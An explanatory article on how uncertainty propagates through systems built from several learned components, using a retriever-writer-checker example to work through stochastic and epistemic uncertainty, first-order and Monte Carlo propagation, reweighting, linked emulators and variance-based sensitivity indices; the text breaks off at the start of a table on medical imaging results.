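# How uncertainty propagates through systems built from several learned components

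## Systems of several learned components and two kinds of uncertainty

Many AI systems combine several trained models. A question-answering service may use one model to search a document collection, another to write an answer from the search results, and a third to check the answer before a user sees it. A driverless car may feed camera images to a detector, the detector's output to a model that predicts where other road users will go, and those predictions to a planner. Each model errs at some rate, and its makers know that rate only roughly. Researchers who study uncertainty propagation try to work out how these errors, and the uncertainty about their rates, affect the system's output, and how that effect depends on the way the models are connected.

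A compound system is one whose output depends on at least two components learned from data. A component is a single model, tool or rule with defined inputs and outputs. *From Standalone LLMs to Integrated Intelligence* (2025), a survey, traces the recent term "compound AI systems" to a post from the Berkeley Artificial Intelligence Research laboratory. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), another survey, credits Zaharia and colleagues (2024) with the usual definition of them as systems that tackle AI tasks with multiple interacting components. Writers also use "multi-agent system" and "language model pipeline" to mean much the same thing. The first survey requires the system to include a large language model, which would exclude many driverless cars. Zaharia's definition includes a single language model with a calculator attached, which has only one learned component. Systems with two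 learned components are harder because someone must estimate an error rate for each, and both may have learned from the same data.

*Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) treats "workflow topology", the way components are connected, as a design decision separate from the selection of models, control logic and tools. In a feed-forward system, the components can be ordered so that each sends its output only to later ones. In a feedback system, at least one path leads from a component's output back to its own input. A checker whose rejections trigger a new search creates such a path. A service that adds its accepted answers to the collection it searches the next day also creates one, but this loop takes a day to close and is easier to miss. Feed-forward systems fit naturally into Bayesian networks, which are graphs of probabilities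 whose arrows never form a cycle. Feedback introduces a cycle, so the system no longer fits naturally, and it can change the size of the uncertainty as well as its route.

Components often pass along some indication of how far to trust them. An uncertainty signal is any number, set or label that a later component or a person treats as evidence of uncertainty, even if it is poor evidence. Examples include a search engine's relevance score, a list of three candidate answers and a "reject" label. Propagation means working out, or passing on, what uncertainty in one component implies for later components and for the output. Engineers use the word in nearly this sense. *Navigating Uncertainties in Machine Learning for Structural Dynamics* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2024) describes forward propagation as tracing uncertainty from a system's inputs and parameters through to the prediction.

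A good signal is calibrated, which means that stated confidence matches observed frequency, so 80% of the answers given 80% confidence are correct. Calibration depends on a component's inputs as well as the component itself. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, a review chapter for physicists, explain that a classifier's probabilities reflect the class frequencies in its training data and become wrong when those frequencies change. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If half the answers it receives are correct, an accepted answer is correct 83% of the time (0.475 out of 0.575). If nine in ten are correct, the figure is 98%. A confidence of 83% for every accepted answer is therefore calibrated in the first case but much too low in the second. Bayes' theorem can correct the figure if both sets of class frequencies are known.

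### The running example

Most of the calculations that follow use one small feed-forward system. A user asks a question, the retriever looks for a passage that contains the answer, the writer composes an answer from that passage, and the checker accepts or rejects the answer.

| Component | What it does | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Retriever | finds the right passage | 90% |
| Writer | answers correctly, given the right passage | 95% |
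| Writer | answers correctly, given a wrong passage | 20% |
| Checker | accepts a correct answer | 95% |
| Checker | accepts a wrong answer | 20% |

The figures are invented and rounded to make hand calculation easy. The writer's 20% allows for answers it learned in training. The checker's two rates depend only on whether the answer is correct, so it is equally likely to catch a wrong answer whether that answer came from the right passage or a wrong one. Real checkers may well violate that assumption, and some later calculations relax it.

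### Stochastic and epistemic uncertainty

Even an operator who knew that the retriever's success rate was exactly 90% could not tell whether it would fail on the next question. This is stochastic uncertainty, which much of the literature calls aleatoric, and it remains even when the process is fully known. But nobody knows the success rate exactly. If the 90% comes from a test in which the retriever found the right passage for 90 of 100 questions, Wilson's formula, a standard one for proportions, gives a 95% confidence interval from about 83% to 94%. That spread is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from lack of knowledge and which more data or a better model could reduce. A test of 10,000 questions with the same success rate would narrow the interval to between 89.4% and 90.6%, but the retriever would still fail on about one question in ten.

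Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2019), in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, illustrate the difference between the two kinds of uncertainty with two guesses between "head" and "tail", one about a coin flip and the other about the meaning of the Swahili word *kichwa*. A person may give even odds on both, but can resolve only the second by checking a dictionary. They also borrow the example of a weather forecaster who is quite sure that the chance of rain is 50% on one day, but whose 20% for another day is a shaky guess based on little data. They concede that the source of the uncertainty may not matter to someone forced to make a single decision. It matters when the decision-maker can refuse to decide, wait, or look for information.

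The distinction also matters when a system runs more than once. Suppose an operator expects each of two systems to fail in 1% of uses. The operator knows that the first system's failure rate is 1%, so its chance of 100 uses without a failure is 0.99^100, or 36.6%. The operator knows only that the second system's rate is either 0% or 2%, with equal probability. Its chance of 100 uses without a failure is 100% if the rate is 0% and 13.3% if the rate is 2%, which averages to 56.6%. Both systems are equally likely to fail on the next use, but their chances of getting through 100 uses without a failure differ by 20 percentage points.

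In general, if *r* is the unknown failure rate and E denotes the average over what the operator believes about it, then

P(no failure in *n* uses) = E[(1 − *r*)ⁿ].

For two or more uses, (1 − *r*)ⁿ curves upward as a function of *r*, so spreading belief around a fixed average always raises the chance of no failures. The same spread also makes many failures more likely. Both operators expect one failure in 100 uses, but the chance of five or more is 0.3% when the rate is surely 1%, and 2.5% when it is equally likely to be 0% or 2%. An insurer who treated the uncertain rate as a known 1% would underprice the risk of five or more failures by a factor of about seven.

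The two operators also learn differently. After 100 uses without a failure, the first still expects 1% of future uses to fail, because he already knew the rate. The second now gives the 2% rate a probability of only 12%, and puts the chance that the next use fails at 0.23%. A single failure would have shown that the rate was 2%. These differences arise because the second system has one unknown rate that applies to every use, whereas luck is independent from one use to the next.

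Machine-learning researchers usually apply the distinction one level further down, to a model's uncertainty about a single answer rather than an operator's uncertainty about a model's error rate. Their most common formula, which became popular through work by Gal and colleagues in 2016 and 2017, splits the entropy *H* of a prediction *Y*, a measure of its unpredictability in bits:

H(*Y*) = I(*Y*; Θ) + E[H(*Y* | Θ)].

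Here Θ stands for the model's unknown parameters. The last term is the average unpredictability that would remain if the parameters were known, and researchers treat it as stochastic. The middle term, the mutual information, is the unpredictability that knowing the parameters would remove, and they treat it as epistemic. The formula also holds when Θ is the failure rate. For one use of either system above, the total is 0.081 bits. All of it is stochastic when the operator knows the rate. When the rate could be either 0% or 2%, 0.071 bits are stochastic and 0.010 are epistemic. The epistemic part is only an eighth of the total for a single use, but it accounts for the whole 20-point gap over a hundred uses.

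### The dispute over the distinction

These examples separate the two kinds of uncertainty cleanly because they stipulate what varies from use to use and what stays fixed. In practice, someone has to decide this, and the label depends on the decision. Hüllermeier and Waegeman point out that two classes that overlap heavily on one feature may separate completely when a second is added. *JUCAL* (2026) presents a method for calibrating both kinds together, which would benefit from a clear distinction between them. It defines aleatoric uncertainty as what would remain even with perfect knowledge of the distribution, but acknowledges that measuring additional features can reduce it. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) concludes more generally that the boundary reflects where the analyst chose to stop refining. It adds an "ontological" kind of uncertainty, about whether the chosen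 variables and categories are adequate.

When a system can ask questions, the boundary between stochastic and reducible uncertainty moves while the system runs. Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025) give an example in *Position*, a position paper on language-model agents (language models that act over several steps, for instance by conversing or calling tools). A user asks when the first Harry Potter film came out. If the user doesn't name a country, the answer is uncertain however much the model has learned, so the uncertainty looks stochastic. A chatbot can remove it by asking "in which country?" Such questions are common. The paper cites a finding by Min and colleagues (2020) that 56% of the test questions in Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, are ambiguous in some similar way. Some of the retriever's 10% could also come from ambiguous questions, and would become reducible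 once an engineer added a clarifying step. Kirchhof and colleagues agree here with the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), who hold that modellers use the labels only to mark which uncertainties they intend to reduce.

Their other objection holds even when the inputs stay fixed. Suppose a learner has ruled out all but two models, one that predicts yes with certainty and one that predicts no with certainty. Researchers who define epistemic uncertainty as disagreement between plausible models would call this the maximum, while those who define it by the number of plausible models would call it nearly the minimum. Those who define it as distance from the training data couldn't say, because the example doesn't give that distance. The operator who believes the rate is either 0% or 2% is in a milder version of this position. The 56.6% is the same under all three definitions, because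 the calculation uses the probabilities of the two rates and the fact that one rate governs all 100 uses. The disagreement over definitions is a bigger problem for people who want one score per answer than for people who carry the whole distribution forward.

Components usually pass on a score for each answer, and there is empirical evidence against the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty in such scores. Kirchhof and colleagues report measurements by Mucsányi and colleagues (2024), who estimated both kinds with a wide range of methods. The two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999, so they put inputs in nearly the same order. Scores meant for stochastic uncertainty were also about as good at detecting unfamiliar inputs, supposedly an epistemic task, as scores meant for epistemic uncertainty. The high correlation does not prove that the two quantities are the same,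 since blurry images may also tend to be unfamiliar ones. But when a later component receives both scores, the second adds little information.

Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, disputes the usual interpretation of the mutual-information formula, that epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data removes. Adapted to the running example, his construction is a retriever tested only on contract law questions, whose next user will ask about tax. The retriever either works on tax or doesn't, with even odds, and the contract questions give no evidence about which. By the formula, the uncertainty about the tax question is one bit, all of it epistemic. A million more contract questions would leave it at one bit, while a single tax test question would remove it. Young concludes that reducibility depends on which data one can get, and he distinguishes uncertainty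 that more of the same data would remove from uncertainty that only data from elsewhere would remove.

The result does not depend on having zero overlap between test and use, which is an extreme case. If one test question in a thousand concerns tax, a test of 100 questions still has a 90% chance of containing none. The tester's interval of 83% to 94% deserves the same suspicion, because it relies on future questions resembling the test questions.

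Young's findings on ensembles matter more directly for compound systems. An ensemble is a set of networks trained separately for the same task, and engineers commonly treat disagreement among its members as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. Young proves that if every member learns the same ideal prediction, disagreement falls to zero while the true epistemic uncertainty stays positive. If the members instead fit one fixed dataset exactly, their disagreement reflects the random numbers that training started from, and a training option sets its scale. In his experiments, the ensemble's estimate fell by three orders of magnitude while the true value stayed flat. Low disagreement therefore does not guarantee low epistemic uncertainty. He constructed these problems so that the true value could be computed, and how close any deployed ensemble comes to either case is an open question.

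In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024) argue for replacing the two terms because researchers use them for more than two quantities, including a model's own unpredictability, the noise in the data, and accuracy against the truth. By their analysis, the mutual-information term only estimates how much unlimited data would reduce uncertainty, and the estimate can be badly wrong when data is finite. They propose starting from a decision and the loss attached to each outcome, then deriving the measure of uncertainty from that loss. Squared error leads to variance, and logarithmic loss leads to entropy. The 100-use example supports this approach. An operator who pays a fixed sum per failure expects to pay the same for both systems and can ignore the distinction, but an operator who loses a contract at the first failure has to consider it.

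The replies defend the terms more than the practice. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, show that once a modeller has chosen a loss, the expected loss splits into both terms and a third, the bias, which measures how far the model's average prediction lies from reality. Logarithmic loss yields the formula above, and other losses yield rival measures from the literature. They argue that the measures disagree because they are based on different losses, so they do not contradict each other. They also cite Sale and colleagues (2026), who hold that the distinction is sound and attribute the problems to current mathematical frameworks.

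This explains a good deal, but it doesn't help the user of an uncertainty signal, because a model can compute its own two terms but not the bias, which requires access to the truth. If every member of an ensemble confidently picks the same wrong passage, the mutual information is zero and the error is entirely bias. Alamri and colleagues treat the bias as a matter of outside grounding rather than uncertainty, while other researchers they discuss count it as epistemic and fault the estimators for missing it. Under either classification, the writing component still receives the wrong passage with a reassuring score.

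Kirchhof and colleagues also concede that the terms convey a rough intention and remain useful in training, especially for choosing which data to collect. They ask only that authors define the terms at each use. They would like chatbots to explain their doubts to people in words, but accept that a calibrated number works better when the recipient is another automated system, as is usual inside a compound system. In *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents*, Oh, Park and colleagues (2026) complain that most research still covers single answers to single questions, so there is less evidence on how useful such numbers remain after several hand-overs between components.

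The distinction holds only relative to a stated system and a stated stream of uses. Uncertainty is stochastic when it comes from something that varies from use to use, and epistemic when it comes from a value that is unknown but the same for every use. For an unchanged retriever and questions like those in the test, the one-in-ten chance of a miss is stochastic and the spread from 83% to 94% is epistemic. If the users change or an engineer adds a clarifying step, both figures need to be measured again.

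## Computing how uncertainty passes along a chain

The simplest calculation for two components in series needs three numbers: the variance of each component's own error, and the slope of the second component, meaning how far its output moves when its input moves by one unit. Suppose the first component's output *X* has mean μ and variance σ₁². The second produces *Y* = *g*(*X*) + ε, where ε is its own error, with mean zero and variance σ₂², independent of *X*. Near μ, a tangent line can stand in for *g*:

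*Y* ≈ *g*(μ) + *g*′(μ)(*X* − μ) + ε.

The first term is a constant and has no variance. Multiplying a random quantity by a constant multiplies its variance by the square of that constant, and the variances of independent quantities add, so

Var(*Y*) ≈ *g*′(μ)² σ₁² + σ₂².

With standard deviations of 1 and a slope of 2, the output variance is 4 + 1 = 5. The first component contributes four fifths of this variance, even though both components are equally noisy. JCGM (2023), an international committee's guide to stating measurement error, calls the general version of this formula the law of propagation of uncertainty. If the two errors were correlated, as when components fail together, the formula would need a covariance term.

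In a longer chain, the output variance of one step becomes the input variance of the next. With slopes of 2 throughout, the variance grows from 1 to 5, 21 and 85 over four components, and early errors account for most of it. With slopes of one half, it rises from 1 to 1.25, 1.31 and 1.33, then stays at about that level however many components follow, because early errors shrink at each step.

The first-order rule can be accurate even when the function is curved. A car travelling at 20 m/s and braking at 8 m/s² stops in 25 m, and the stopping distance grows with the square of the speed. If the speed estimate has a standard deviation of 2 m/s, the rule gives a standard deviation of 5 m for the stopping distance, and the exact figure for a normally distributed speed is 5.01 m. With a standard deviation of 10 m/s, the true average stopping distance is 31.25 m, but the rule still gives 25 m. The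 rule's accuracy depends on how much the function bends over the range the input is likely to cover. *A software framework for stochastic model predictive control of nonlinear continuous-time systems* (2024) lists limited bending over this range among the rule's assumptions, along with a differentiable function and an input that its mean and covariance describe well enough.

### A braking rule that defeats the tangent line

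Suppose a perception component estimates the distance to an obstacle as 20 m, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 3 m, and a planner outputs 1 (brake) if the distance is below 18 m and 0 otherwise. The slope of the planner's output is zero at 20 m, so the first-order rule gives an output variance of zero. But 18 m is two thirds of a standard deviation below the estimate, and a normal variable falls at least that far below its mean 25% of the time. The planner's output therefore has a standard deviation of 0.43, close to the maximum of 0.5 for any yes-or-no output.

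The rule would again give zero at an estimated 30 m, which is right for practical purposes because the chance of braking is about 3 in 100,000. The slope alone is not enough to tell the two cases apart. The Morning Paper's *Uncertainty propagation in data processing systems*, a summary of work by Manousakis and colleagues (2018), describes a sensible policy of using the tangent line when the input's spread lies mostly within a smooth stretch of the function, and sampling when it crosses a jump. Manousakis and colleagues built this into a data-processing framework and modified ten applications to use it. The tangent-line method slowed them by only 6% on average when programmers supplied the derivatives. It was highly accurate for six of the ten, but could be noticeably off where the input errors were large.

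Compound systems contain many such jumps. A retriever passes on only the top-ranked passage, a checker accepts or rejects its input, and a detector discards objects that score below a cutoff. Kinks inside a neural network can also limit the tangent-line approximation. *Uncertainty propagation in auto-regressive random neural network models* (2026) notes that for networks built from a common piecewise linear unit, the approximation is exact until a disturbance moves some unit from one linear piece to another.

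### Monte Carlo sampling, plain and nested

Monte Carlo propagation runs the chain many times with random inputs instead of using slopes. For each run, the analyst draws a value for every uncertain input, has each component add its own random error, and records the output. The recorded outputs approximate the whole output distribution, including any jumps. For the braking rule, 10,000 draws of the distance would give about 2,525 decisions to brake. JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) sets out the method as a supplement to the committee's first-order guide.

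Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. For the 25% chance of braking, the standard error is 4.3 percentage points with 100 draws and 0.43 with 10,000. *Uncertainty propagation through trained multi-layer perceptrons* (2026) confirms this rate for between a thousand and a million draws, using exact formulas for the mean and variance of a small trained network's output. Estimating the rate of a rare failure takes many more draws than estimating that of a common one. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, a simulation of 10,000 uses has a 37% chance of showing no failures, and estimating the rate to within about a tenth of its value takes around a million draws.

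Plain sampling also mixes the two kinds of uncertainty. To keep them apart, analysts put one loop inside another. The outer loop draws a version of the system, with one plausible value for everything that is unknown but fixed, such as the retriever's true success rate or the weights of a trained network. The inner loop holds that version still and runs it repeatedly with fresh noise. Variation within an inner loop is stochastic, and variation between the averages of different inner loops is epistemic. The law of total variance states that the two add up to the whole:

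Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | Θ)] + Var(E[*Y* | Θ]).

Θ again stands for the unknown fixed quantities, so the first term is the stochastic part and the second is the epistemic part. This formula is the variance counterpart of the entropy formula in the previous section. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2024) traces the formula's use in regression models to Depeweg and colleagues (2018) and applies it to classifiers.

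In the running example, the retriever's 90% came from a test of 100 questions, which leaves a standard deviation of 3 points on the true rate. Treat the writer's two rates as known for the moment. The chance that the writer's answer is correct is then 0.2 + 0.75*r*, where *r* is the retriever's rate, or 87.5% on average with a standard deviation of 2.25 points. The number of correct answers in a batch has these variances:

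| Questions in the batch | Stochastic variance | Epistemic variance | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.109 | 0.0005 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 10.9 | 5.1 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 109 | 506 | 82% |

The stochastic variance grows in proportion to the number of questions, but the epistemic variance grows with the square of that number, because one unknown rate governs the whole batch. A programmer who merged the loops and drew a new retriever rate for each question would get a variance of 109 for the batch of 1,000 instead of the correct 615. The same mistake is possible when a chain uses one learned model at several steps. *Gaussian processes for dynamics learning in model predictive control* (2025), a review of learned models for controllers, warns that repeated one-step predictions implicitly neglect correlations between states that are further apart.

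Nested sampling misses any bias that every version in the outer loop shares, such as one that arises because no network of the chosen design can represent the truth. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) calls this systematic epistemic uncertainty, which persists even with unlimited data until someone corrects the modelling assumptions.

The number of runs is the product of the two loop sizes. A thousand versions with a thousand runs each require a million runs of the whole chain, which would take 23 days on one machine at two seconds per run. A chain needs only two loops however many components it has, because each outer draw picks a version of every component and each inner run goes through all of them in order.

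Using fewer inner runs saves time but inflates the estimated epistemic variance, because an average over a few noisy runs is itself noisy. For the batch of 100 questions, ten inner runs per version would leave a tenth of the stochastic variance in the averages and raise the apparent epistemic variance from 5.1 to 6.2. An analyst can estimate that excess and subtract it. There is no such simple correction when estimating the probability that the system's true accuracy is below 85%, because noise pushes some versions' averages across the 85% line in each direction. According to *On the Pitfalls of Nested Monte Carlo* (2016), most calculations of this kind converge to the true value only if the number of inner runs grows along with the number of outer samples.

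Nested sampling therefore needs many more runs than plain Monte Carlo to gain the same precision. Plain Monte Carlo needs 100 times as many runs to make its typical error ten times smaller. *On Nesting Monte Carlo Estimators* (2017) gives bounds under which nested sampling needs 10,000 times as many in general, and 1,000 times as many if the quantity depends smoothly on the inner averages. *Multilevel nested simulation for efficient risk estimation* (2018) describes an adaptive scheme that varies the number of inner runs from version to version, which reduces the factor to about 316. It also develops a multilevel method that uses mostly short inner loops and a few long ones to correct the result.

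### How random error upstream exposes ignorance downstream

The first-order rule treats the second component's own variance as a fixed number. For a learned component it usually depends on the input, because the component knows more about some inputs than others. Write *W* for the upstream output, and μ_g(*W*) and σ_g²(*W*) for the downstream model's mean prediction and its uncertainty about that prediction. The law of total variance then gives

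Var(*Y*) = Var(μ_g(*W*)) + E[σ_g²(*W*)].

The first term is the uncertainty from upstream, and the second is the downstream model's own. *Linked Gaussian Process Emulation for Systems of Computer Models using Matérn Kernels* (Ming and Guillas, 2019) uses this split to decide which model in a chain to improve. If μ_g is a straight line and σ_g² is constant, the formula reduces to the first-order rule.

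The second term couples the two kinds of uncertainty because it averages the downstream model's epistemic variance over all the inputs that the upstream component might send. More random noise upstream can therefore raise epistemic uncertainty downstream, even if the downstream model has not changed. Suppose the epistemic variance is 0.1(1 + *d*²), where *d* is the input's distance from the centre of the training data. At the centre, the variance is 0.1. If upstream noise scatters the inputs around the centre with a standard deviation of 3, the average variance is 0.1 × (1 + 9) = 1.0, which is ten times as high. The first-order rule does not capture this increase because it evaluates the variance only at the centre.

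Retrieval systems have a discrete version of the same effect. Suppose the test of 100 questions was also used to estimate the writer's accuracy rates. The retriever missed on ten questions, and the writer still answered two of those correctly. Those ten questions are the only evidence for the writer's 20% accuracy on wrong passages, and Wilson's formula gives a range of 6% to 51% for the true rate. While the retriever misses 10% of the time, this uncertainty gives the writer's overall accuracy a range of 4.5 points, from 86.1% to 90.6%. If harder questions raised the miss rate to 30%, the range would be three times as wide, from 68.2% to 81.8%. The tester would know as much about the writer as before, but the writer would face more of the cases that the test barely covered.

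An engineer can reduce the extra uncertainty either by making the retriever miss less often or by testing the writer on more wrong passages. If the writer answered correctly for 20 of 100 wrong passages, the interval for its accuracy on such passages would narrow to between 13% and 29%. Testing the writer probably takes less work, since wrong passages are easy to produce on purpose.

For neural networks, the argument depends on epistemic uncertainty rising as inputs get further from the training data. *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?* (2017) found this pattern when it compared training and test sets at varying distances, while the estimate of stochastic uncertainty stayed roughly constant. But a model's estimate can differ from the true uncertainty, as Young's ensembles showed, so it may not rise when an input is unfamiliar.

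The common shortcut of measuring each stage's uncertainty separately and adding the results also loses the coupling. Péron, Calafiura and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation for ACORN, a geometric deep learning tracking pipeline*, study a chain of learned models that reconstructs particle tracks from detector hits. They write down the law of total variance for the chain, but explain that it can't be solved on paper because the two functions in it have no formula, so they sample instead. One stage, the filter, scores possible links between hits and drops those below 0.05. They run it 100 times with dropout, which switches off random parts of a network on each run, and pass the 100 resulting graphs to the next network with its own dropout turned off. They also run that next network 100 times with dropout on, using the filter's ordinary output, and add the two uncertainties.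 The second measurement gives σ_g² at one input rather than its average over the inputs a varying filter could produce, so the sum leaves out the coupling.

Péron and colleagues also compute a link's uncertainty only from the runs in which it survives the cutoff, so a link that survives in 47 of the 100 runs is judged on those 47 scores. If it scored 0.9 in all of them, it would appear certain, even though the filter deleted it in most runs. They reverse Ming and Guillas's names for the two terms, calling Var(μ_g(*W*)) intrinsic to the later model and the other term propagated. Ming and Guillas's reading must be right, because Var(μ_g(*W*)) vanishes when the upstream output is fixed.

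### Analysing components separately and reweighting

Sampling a whole chain assumes that someone can run the whole chain. The components may belong to different teams or companies, and a change to the first one makes every downstream result out of date. Amaral, Allaire and Willcox (2014), in *A decomposition-based approach to uncertainty analysis of feed-forward multicomponent systems*, offer a method for this situation. Each team first guesses a wide distribution for its component's inputs, called the proposal, draws samples from it, runs the component and stores the inputs and outputs. Later, when the upstream analysis shows how the inputs are really distributed, the analyst gives each stored sample a weight proportional to

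(true probability density of the input) / (proposal density of the input).

The weighted outputs then approximate what the component would have produced with the real inputs, so the component doesn't need to be rerun. The procedure is repeated down the chain, and each component's reweighted outputs serve as the true input distribution for the next.

The same weighting can be done by hand for the writer. Suppose its team tested it on 100 right passages and 100 wrong ones, and it answered correctly on 95 and 20 of them, for an overall accuracy of 57.5%. In use, 90% of the retriever's passages will be right, so each result from a right passage gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8, and each result from a wrong one gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted accuracy is 87.5%, which matches the direct calculation, 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.20. If the retriever's team raised its share of right passages to 95%, the writer's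 team could update the figure by changing the two weights. If the writer's team had tested only right passages, weighting couldn't correct the figure, because there would be no results from wrong passages to scale up, so the proposal has to cover everything the upstream component might send.

A proposal distribution wide enough to cover everything wastes samples. Amaral and colleagues measure this with the effective sample size, 1/Σ*w*² for weights *w* that sum to one. The writer's 200 tests have an effective size of 122. In their own trial with 256 samples, widening the proposal from a variance of 1.5 to 3, 6 and 12 cut the effective size from 220 to 140, 75 and 40. With the same number of samples per component, the method has a larger error than simulating the whole system, which they present as the trade-off for being able to work on components separately.

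Reweighting each input on its own would also lose the dependence between components that share a source. In a test case from the paper, three independent inputs each have a variance of 1. The first component adds inputs one and two, the second adds inputs two and three, and the third adds the two results. Input two therefore counts twice, and the output variance is 1 + 4 + 1 = 6. Treating the two intermediate results as independent would give 2 + 2 = 4. The method avoids this error by rebuilding the joint distribution of the intermediate results from how each one depends on the shared input.

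Amaral and colleagues applied the method to a gas turbine blade, with four components for heat transfer, blade lifetime, engine performance and revenue. With 8,192 samples per component, the revenue distribution came close to that of a full simulation. They then changed several input distributions and recomputed the result without running any component again. The method is guaranteed to converge only for feed-forward systems with continuous inputs and piecewise smooth components. It also has to estimate probability densities from samples, which is practical for a handful of temperatures and flow rates. For a component that reads text, an analyst would first have to reduce the input to a few categories, such as right and wrong passages, and assume that nothing else about the passage affects the answer.

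### Linked emulators

When a component is a slow simulator, engineers often replace it with an emulator, a fast statistical model fitted to a limited number of the simulator's runs. A Gaussian-process emulator gives a mean and a variance for every input, and the variance is smaller near past runs than far from them. To link two emulators, engineers feed the first one's whole output distribution into the second. The exact result is an integral over all the values the first might produce, and in general it is not a normal distribution and has no formula. But Kyzyurova and colleagues (2018) found formulas for its mean and variance under certain conditions, and a normal distribution with that mean and variance then approximates the exact one.

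The formulas exist because a Gaussian process predicts by adding up bumps, one for each past run, and the average height of a bump under normally distributed input noise has a simple expression. For the bump exp(−(*w* − *w*ᵢ)²/γ²), where γ sets the width and the input has mean μ and variance σ², it is

(1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(−1/2) × exp(−(μ − *w*ᵢ)²/(γ² + 2σ²)).

When an input is centred on the top of a bump of height 1 and σ equals γ, the first-order rule gives an output of 1 with no uncertainty, because the top is flat. The formula gives a mean of 0.58, and a similar formula for the square gives a standard deviation of 0.34. A linked emulator therefore accounts for curvature that the first-order rule ignores. It also includes the coupling term, because its variance formula averages σ_g² over the noisy input.

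Kyzyurova's formulas require very smooth bumps of this kind. Ming and Guillas extend them to the rougher Matérn family. In their synthetic test with more than 15 training points, the smooth version's error reached 5 to 10% of the output range for some choices of those points, while the Matérn version's error stayed below about 1%. Their formulas still assume that the upstream outputs are independent and normally distributed. For more than two layers, Ming and Guillas link two at a time and treat each combined result as normal, so the approximation error accumulates. *Closed-form Inference and Prediction in Gaussian Process State-Space Models* (2018) describes the same accumulation in multi-step forecasts, where the error from each step carries into the next.

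Linking emulators does not always beat using a single emulator for the whole system. On a satellite model with three parts, Ming and Guillas found that linking helped with two of the three outputs when training runs were scarce, but the advantage soon disappeared beyond 20 runs. One part was much harder to learn than the others, so knowing the structure helped little. There is better evidence that ignoring upstream uncertainty does harm. *Propagating uncertainty in a network of energy models* (2022) links a heat-demand model to the energy-system model it feeds, and compares the pair with an emulator of the energy-system model alone that treats heat-demand runs as exact inputs. It warns that the second approach makes projections overconfident.

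### Dividing the variance among its sources

With the output variance in hand, an engineer will want to know which component to work on. The first-order Sobol index of an input *X*ᵢ is the share of the output variance that would disappear, on average, if someone learned the value of that input:

*S*ᵢ = Var(E[*Y* | *X*ᵢ]) / Var(*Y*).

Hagel, Mäkelburg and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-aware Design Decisions through Probabilistic Uncertainty Quantification and Consistent Merging*, compute how much each of three parts in a car brake contributes to the variance of their combined thickness. The opening in the caliper has to fit a friction pad, its backing plate and the disc, whose thicknesses add up to 40 mm with a standard deviation of 1.73 mm. The indices, or shares of the variance, are 0.58 for the pad, 0.31 for the disc and 0.11 for the plate. Halving the standard deviation of the pad's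 thickness would reduce the standard deviation of the total to 1.30 mm, whereas removing all variation in the plate's thickness would reduce it only to 1.63 mm.

The same calculation shows which of the running example's rates deserves more testing. After 100 questions, the standard deviations are 3.0 points for the retriever's 90%, 2.3 for the writer's 95% on right passages and 12.6 for its 20% on wrong ones. A one-point change in each rate changes the writer's overall accuracy by 0.75, 0.9 and 0.1 points respectively. By the first-order rule, the overall accuracy of 87.5% has a standard deviation of 3.3 points, and the three rates account for 46%, 39% and 15% of its variance. The writer's rate on wrong passages is the least certain of the three but contributes least to the variance, because the writer seldom receives a wrong passage. If the retriever missed 30% of the time and the three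 standard deviations stayed the same, the writer's rate on wrong passages would account for 65% of the variance.

First-order indices add up to one only when each input acts separately. Suppose a wrong answer gets through only if two independent checkers both fail, and each fails 10% of the time. If one checker works, the error is caught whatever the other does, but if it fails, the outcome depends on the other. Each checker has a first-order index of only 9%, and the remaining 82% of the variance comes from their interaction. An engineer who looked only at first-order indices might conclude that neither checker mattered much. The total-order index, which credits each input with every interaction it takes part in, is 91% for each checker. Total-order indices can rank the sources, but they don't divide the variance into shares because they count each interaction more than once.

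Reading Sobol indices as shares also requires independent inputs, as *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) explains. If the output is the sum of two equally variable inputs with a correlation of 0.8, learning either one reveals most of the other, and each gets an index of 0.9. In *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs*, Iooss and Prieur (2017) recommend Shapley effects, an alternative from game theory that averages what each input adds over every possible order of learning the inputs. Here the first input learned contributes 0.9 and the second 0.1, so each gets 0.5. Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to one, but they can still mislead someone looking for a component to repair. If the output depended only on the first input, the second would still get an effect of 0.32 because of its correlation with the first.

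Estimating any of these indices for a component with its own randomness again requires nested loops. *Regularizing nested Monte Carlo Sobol' index estimators to balance the trade-off* (2022) studies how to split a fixed number of runs between exploring new inputs and repeating old ones to average out the noise. Because the indices divide up variance, they assign none of it to a constant error. For example, a distance sensor that always reads two metres too long has an index of zero if nobody suspects the fault.

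## Measured results from imaging, driving and security pipelines

Researchers who pass uncertainty from one trained network to the next usually hope to reduce errors and to produce a final uncertainty estimate that people can trust. The running example shows that a system can achieve either one without the other. Its writer is right 87.5% of the time. If it reports 95% confidence in every answer, an engineer can calibrate it by changing that number to 87.5%, but this corrects no answers. Suppose instead that the retriever flags half of its wrong passages, and that the writer answers from memory when a passage is flagged and is right 40% of the time in those cases. Accuracy rises to 88.5%, but the reported 95% confidence is still too high.

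Most of the published measurements date from 2021 to 2024 and used components from that period, so newer components may not show gains of the same size. More of them assess accuracy than the uncertainty of the system's final output.

### Effects on accuracy

The clearest evidence that propagating uncertainty improves results comes from medical imaging. In *Propagating Uncertainty Across Cascaded Medical Imaging Tasks for Improved Deep Learning Inference*, Mehta, Christinck and colleagues (2021) joined two networks in each of three tasks that use magnetic resonance scans.

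| Condition | First network | Second network | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
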